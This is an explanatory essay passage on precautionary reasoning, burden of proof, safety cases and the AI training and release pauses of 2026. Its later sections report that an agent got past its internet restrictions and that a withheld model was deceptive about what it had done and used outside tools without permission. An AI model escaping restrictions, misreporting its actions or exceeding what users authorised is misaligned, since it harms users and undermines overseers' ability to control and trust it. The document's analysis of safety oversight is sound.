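Perplexity can keep improving after a model has reached 100% on an exam, which makes it useful in a trigger. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

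### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a more general rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Under the mild version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage because of scientific uncertainty.

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues defend a much stricter version in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), but limit it to ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. If people have reason to suspect that an action risks ruin, its supporters must show with near certainty that it is safe. Taleb and colleagues leave local harms to ordinary risk management.

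The main argument is that a small risk of ruin grows with repetition. If each release of a powerful model carried an independent one-in-1,000 risk of ruin, the chance of ruin over 1,000 releases would be about 63%. The benefits of earlier releases could not compensate for this, because ruin would also end all later benefits. A one-in-1,000 risk that looks small in a single decision can therefore be unacceptable as a policy.

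The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Approving a new drug may expose patients to side effects, but refusing it may leave them to die of the disease. Sunstein thinks the principle seems clear only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. AI has similar trade-offs. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

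Taleb and colleagues can reply that slower repairs are harmful but not ruinous, so their version of the principle doesn't forbid both options. This reply is weaker when inaction could also be ruinous. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that too long a pause could let an adversary build powerful AI first and use it to destroy the countries that had paused. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, still favours slowing down. When both options carry some risk of ruin, the principle alone cannot settle the choice, and somebody has to compare the probabilities of ruin.

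Another difficulty is deciding how much evidence of a threat to require before applying the principle. If an imaginable route to disaster were enough, the principle would forbid almost any new technology. Taleb and colleagues applied it to genetically modified crops, but many scientists rejected the suggestion that these crops threaten global ruin.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version in 2006, using John Rawls's conditions for the worst-case rule. The rule applies when people lack reliable probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The feared outcomes must also be realistic. In the release example, −100 might be unacceptable, but −8 probably isn't, and a gain of 7 is worth having. Gardiner's conditions therefore support ruling out immediate release but don't require the developer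 to hold the model. Sunstein accepts a similar exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also consider the downsides of precaution.

### Who must prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision usually goes against whoever has the burden of proof. For example, a trial of 1,000 tasks with no failures rules out only failure rates above about three in 1,000. If the limit is one in 1,000, the trial doesn't show whether the model meets it. The release can then go ahead if a regulator has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety.

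| Rule | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition of proven dangers | The regulator must show that the product is dangerous | The product stays on sale |
| Approval before sale, as for new medicines | The company must show that the product is safe enough and works | The product waits |
| Risk "as low as reasonably practicable" | The operator must show that a further safeguard would cost far more than it is worth | The operator adds the safeguard |
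| Capability threshold | The developer must show that its safeguards are adequate once a model crosses the threshold | It depends on who has to prove that the model has crossed |

Koessler and colleagues list "as low as reasonably practicable" among the alternatives to a numerical risk limit. This standard can work with poor probability estimates because engineers only have to compare the cost of one more safeguard with the risk it would remove. But it can leave a large risk in place if every further safeguard is expensive.

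### Safety cases and the doubts about them

A company that has to prove safety can present the proof in a safety case. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument about a particular context, so a case for using a model in a closed laboratory would not justify releasing it to the public.

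The firm with the coding agent might start with the claim that the agent will not permanently destroy the customer database. It would divide this into smaller claims about the permission check, the reviewer and the backup, and attach test results to each. Safety engineers also write down reasons the argument could be wrong, which they call defeaters.

| Kind of doubt | Example at the firm | What could resolve it |
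|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | The agent can delete the backup too | Try it with the agent's own login |
| The evidence is unreliable | The restoration test used a tiny database | Repeat the test at full size |
| The evidence doesn't support the claim | Each safeguard works alone, but they may fail together | Send bad commands through all of them |

In eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University, analysts list doubts about a claim and report how many they have resolved, such as 17 out of 20. Each doubt stays in the document until somebody resolves it, so a reviewer can see what the conclusion still depends on. Any of the remaining three doubts, or one nobody listed, could defeat the claim, so resolving 17 out of 20 doesn't mean the claim has an 85% chance of being true. Confidence in an argument should also fall as it depends on more claims. If a case needs ten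 independent claims to be true and the firm is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 60% sure of all ten.

People can write a safety case without looking hard for problems. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the crash. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades.

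### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published a proposal to require safety documentation before frontier training runs continue. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the proposal includes several measures against the kind of complacency that Haddon-Cave found.

The training team's case would have to cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Another staff member would then write a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and any of them could veto the training run. Training would pause automatically if nobody answered a high-priority alert in time. The company would also need a plan for pausing every affected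 run if a discovery, such as a security flaw, undermined the case.

These rules put the burden of proof on the team that wants to train the model, and any one leader who isn't convinced can stop the training. But everyone with a veto works for a company that benefits when training continues. OpenAI's internal oversight bodies could read the cases, and four outside organisations have begun to assess some of the claims.

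One of the four is Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators.

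By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. Westover thinks using safety cases to set the pace of AI development is a mistake for now. Nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so approval would depend on loose judgement under heavy commercial pressure. He thinks companies would probably continue dangerous development with official approval. Auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

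He also expects the method to prompt action too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, without knowing how well the brakes work. Even a perfect test of whether releasing a model would cause direct harm would not measure the chance that somebody steals the model, or the methods for building it, from a company with poor security.

Westover mainly criticises a system that blocks dangerous releases, while OpenAI's proposal applies earlier, during training, so it could stop some models before they become dangerous. But it doesn't resolve his objection that nobody knows what a convincing safety case would contain. He would start with fixed limits, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research. These are easier to check than a safety case, but they would delay safe and dangerous work alike. Westover accepts this delay because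 he thinks the incidents of 2026 already show that development at full speed is unsafe.

### When nobody can rule a danger out

OpenAI also reverses the burden of proof by treating a model as above a capability threshold unless it can rule this out. In August 2026, it did this with Astra before it had finished its tests. On the evening of 6 August, it concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold for cyber capability. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

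A company that says it "cannot rule out" a danger is still relying on a probability, even if it doesn't state one. Suppose experts give a model a 10% chance of being above a threshold. They use a test that flags 90% of models above the threshold and 20% of those below it. If the test doesn't flag the model, the chance falls to 1.4%. Whether that is low enough to rule out the danger depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions, the company should take precautions at any chance above 1%, including this one.

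OpenAI has not published a cut-off of this kind, so outsiders can't tell whether it applies the same standard to every model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for also leaving it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards that follow. A company could call a model dangerous as a precaution and then accept weak evidence that its safeguards are enough.

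### The pauses of 2026

Companies held back several models and training runs in 2026, and most of the public examples come from OpenAI.

| Date | What OpenAI held back | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Employees' access to a long-running model, later restored in limited form | The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements | It could not rule out Critical cyber capability |
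| By 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release; its largest planned run was still on hold | The Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra |
| September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | An agent had got past its internet restrictions |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and went beyond what users had authorised |

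Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the August slowdown may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk. It was also the most precautionary of these decisions, since OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, while the July and September pauses began after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents the July episode as evidence for releasing models gradually and learning from use.

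In August OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while it trained smaller models and looked for more evidence of alignment. This is close to an adaptive plan, although OpenAI didn't publish what result would allow the run to start.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes The Wall Street Journal's report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and sometimes used outside tools without permission even when this might be unsafe. Altman described the decision as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. If so, the decision shows that OpenAI will withhold a poor product, but is weaker evidence that it would withhold a profitable one. OpenAI also probably lost little by withholding the model, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to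 use the same base model for later versions. Mowshowitz still praised OpenAI for announcing the decision openly.

Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes an Axios report that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether certain unreleased models could ever be released safely. Some also questioned whether to keep training more capable models before safety methods improve. These accounts come from unnamed sources, so outsiders can't judge how common such views are.

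David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and argued publicly that the companies were not being careful enough. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he says people need to look beyond specific rules and laws to the companies' culture. The Nimrod review partly supports him, because a formal requirement did little good when the people meeting it had already decided the aircraft was safe.

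### Pledges to pause

When Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It may now continue if it has no significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do useful safety research. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception if a rival releases a less protected model.

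Whether one developer's pause reduces risk depends on what its competitors do. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster and a fifth, more careful one has a 0.2% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 4.1%.

| What happens when the careful developer pauses | Chance of a disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| The others carry on as before | 3.9% |
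| The others speed up to win its customers, and their risk rises to 1.1% each | 4.3% |
| The others slow down too, and their risk falls to 0.9% each | 3.6% |

Anthropic's argument fits the middle row. Westover expects something closer to the last row, because others have more reason to believe a company that makes a real sacrifice now than one that promises to stop later. Neither has much evidence about how competitors would respond. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic was in a position to hold back its own next large models. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but it told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incidents.

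The delay shows that a company can slow down without a pledge. A pledge mainly helps outsiders, who can see when the company breaks it. When Anthropic changed its policy, Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. But a company that expects to break its promise under pressure may be more honest if it withdraws the promise beforehand.

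A conditional pledge could avoid some of the disadvantage of pausing alone. Each company would promise to stop at a stated level of capability if the others did too, but each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. OpenAI says it paused its own training without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, and its proposal for common limits leaves open who would enforce them.
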